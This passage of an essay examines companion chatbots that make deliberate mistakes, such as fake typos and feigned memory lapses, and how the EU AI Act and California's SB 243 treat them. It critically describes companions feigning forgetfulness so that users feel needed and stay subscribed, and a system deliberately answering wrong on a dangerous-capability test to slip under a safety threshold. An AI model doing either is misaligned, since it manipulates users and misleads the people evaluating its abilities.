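But the tactful friend is protecting the poet's feelings and makes no money from the poem. A companion that pretended not to notice a user's embarrassing typo could pass the same test. A companion that forgets something so that the user will feel needed and renew a subscription fails the test, unless feeling needed is good for the user and an honest companion couldn't provide that feeling.

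In a different defence, which Danaher also describes, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that humanlike cues trigger immediate emotional reactions that don't depend on any false belief. A person can be moved by a robot's sad face while knowing that it's a robot, so the face hasn't deceived them. This may well be true of faces, but it is less convincing for a faked memory lapse, since a user who confides in a chatbot because it seems to have forgotten something is acting on a false belief.

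If Damiano and Dumouchel are right, it is also harder to protect people by telling them the truth, because a reaction that doesn't depend on a false belief may continue after they learn the truth. A companion app could then be fully open about its deliberate mistakes and still profit from people's attachment.

One defence of deliberate mistakes is that users consent to them. An adult can reasonably choose a clumsy companion if the app discloses that some mistakes are deliberate and explains their purpose. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and many of the people Gallup surveyed were under 18. People also agree to the terms before they become attached, and withdrawing consent later may mean losing the companion.

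A useful test of all these defences is whether the company would be willing to tell users what it is doing. It would probably lose few users by admitting that its companion sometimes forgets things on purpose because people find it funny. It might lose many more by admitting that the companion does so because users who comfort it stay subscribed for longer.

### How faked weakness hides real ability

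Deliberate mistakes also make it harder to judge how reliable a machine is. People develop calibrated trust, which is trust that matches a machine's reliability, partly by noticing how often the machine goes wrong. Deliberate mistakes add errors that don't reflect its reliability.

Suppose a chatbot gets 2 answers in 100 wrong by accident and makes another 4 mistakes on purpose, and users notice all 6. If a bad update doubles the accidental errors, users see 8 mistakes. That is only a third more, so they may not notice that the real risk has doubled.

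Planted mistakes could also lead people to trust a chatbot too much. If most of the errors they see are trivial ones that the chatbot corrects at once, they may come to expect it to catch its serious errors too. This could plausibly cause harm, though no experiment appears to have tested the idea.

Researchers who measure what AI systems can do have a similar problem, because they have to infer a system's ability from its test score. Suppose a system can answer 70% of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge but deliberately gets a fifth of those wrong. It will score 56%, the same as a system that can answer only 56%. If safety rules apply only to systems that score at least 60%, they won't apply to the more able system.

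The developer could turn the deliberate mistakes off for testing. Testers would have to trust that the switch works and that the system otherwise behaves the same with the mistakes on. They would also be testing a different version from the one the public uses. Admitting a real limit avoids these problems because it gives users and testers more information about the machine.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

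Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on companion chatbots bans deliberate mistakes as such. Whether a planned typo or a faked memory lapse is legal depends mostly on its consequences and on whether people know they are talking to a machine.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, it bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if significant harm is reasonably likely as a result. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

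A faked memory lapse could meet the first condition. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidance, deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. A chatbot that says it has forgotten something it has stored seems to fit this description, and so might a typing error inserted to make people think a human is typing.

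The other conditions are harder to meet. A typo or a forgotten name rarely causes significant harm by itself, and if planted mistakes raise sales by only a percentage point, it would be hard to show that they materially distorted anyone's behaviour. The ban is more likely to apply when the mistake is part of a larger scheme to manipulate someone. For instance, typing errors might help a chatbot pose as a human lover who asks for money, or faked helplessness might keep a vulnerable teenager talking all night.

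Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even if a company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. This matters for an app that chooses its mistakes by testing which ones lead to the most sales. Loneliness isn't among the listed vulnerabilities, but a lonely 15-year-old might count as vulnerable because of their age.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

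Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, delayed some other parts of the act but not this duty, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amendments also gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and that extension has now ended. Fines for breaking the Article 50 rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

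Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when this is already obvious from the circumstances, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. Deliberate typos would make this exception harder to use, because a chatbot that types like a person is less obviously a machine. But once a provider has told people they are talking to an AI, Article 50 doesn't stop it from adding typos.

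A chatbot that is clearly labelled as an AI doesn't break this duty by faking a lapse of memory, because the duty is to tell people that the system is an AI, not to describe its abilities accurately.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

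Under this law, too, a planned typing error matters mainly because it could make people mistake the chatbot for a human, which would trigger the duty to tell them it isn't one. The law doesn't require a chatbot to be truthful about its memory. It does require operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and people who suffer an injury because an operator breaks the law can sue.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. That requirement might have covered a companion chatbot designed to be attentive on some days and forgetful on others to keep people coming back, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

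More general laws against misleading consumers might still apply to a chatbot that pretends to forget something, especially if this led someone to pay for something. A court might then have to decide whether the chatbot's claim to have forgotten is misleading if the app's privacy policy discloses that it stores every conversation.
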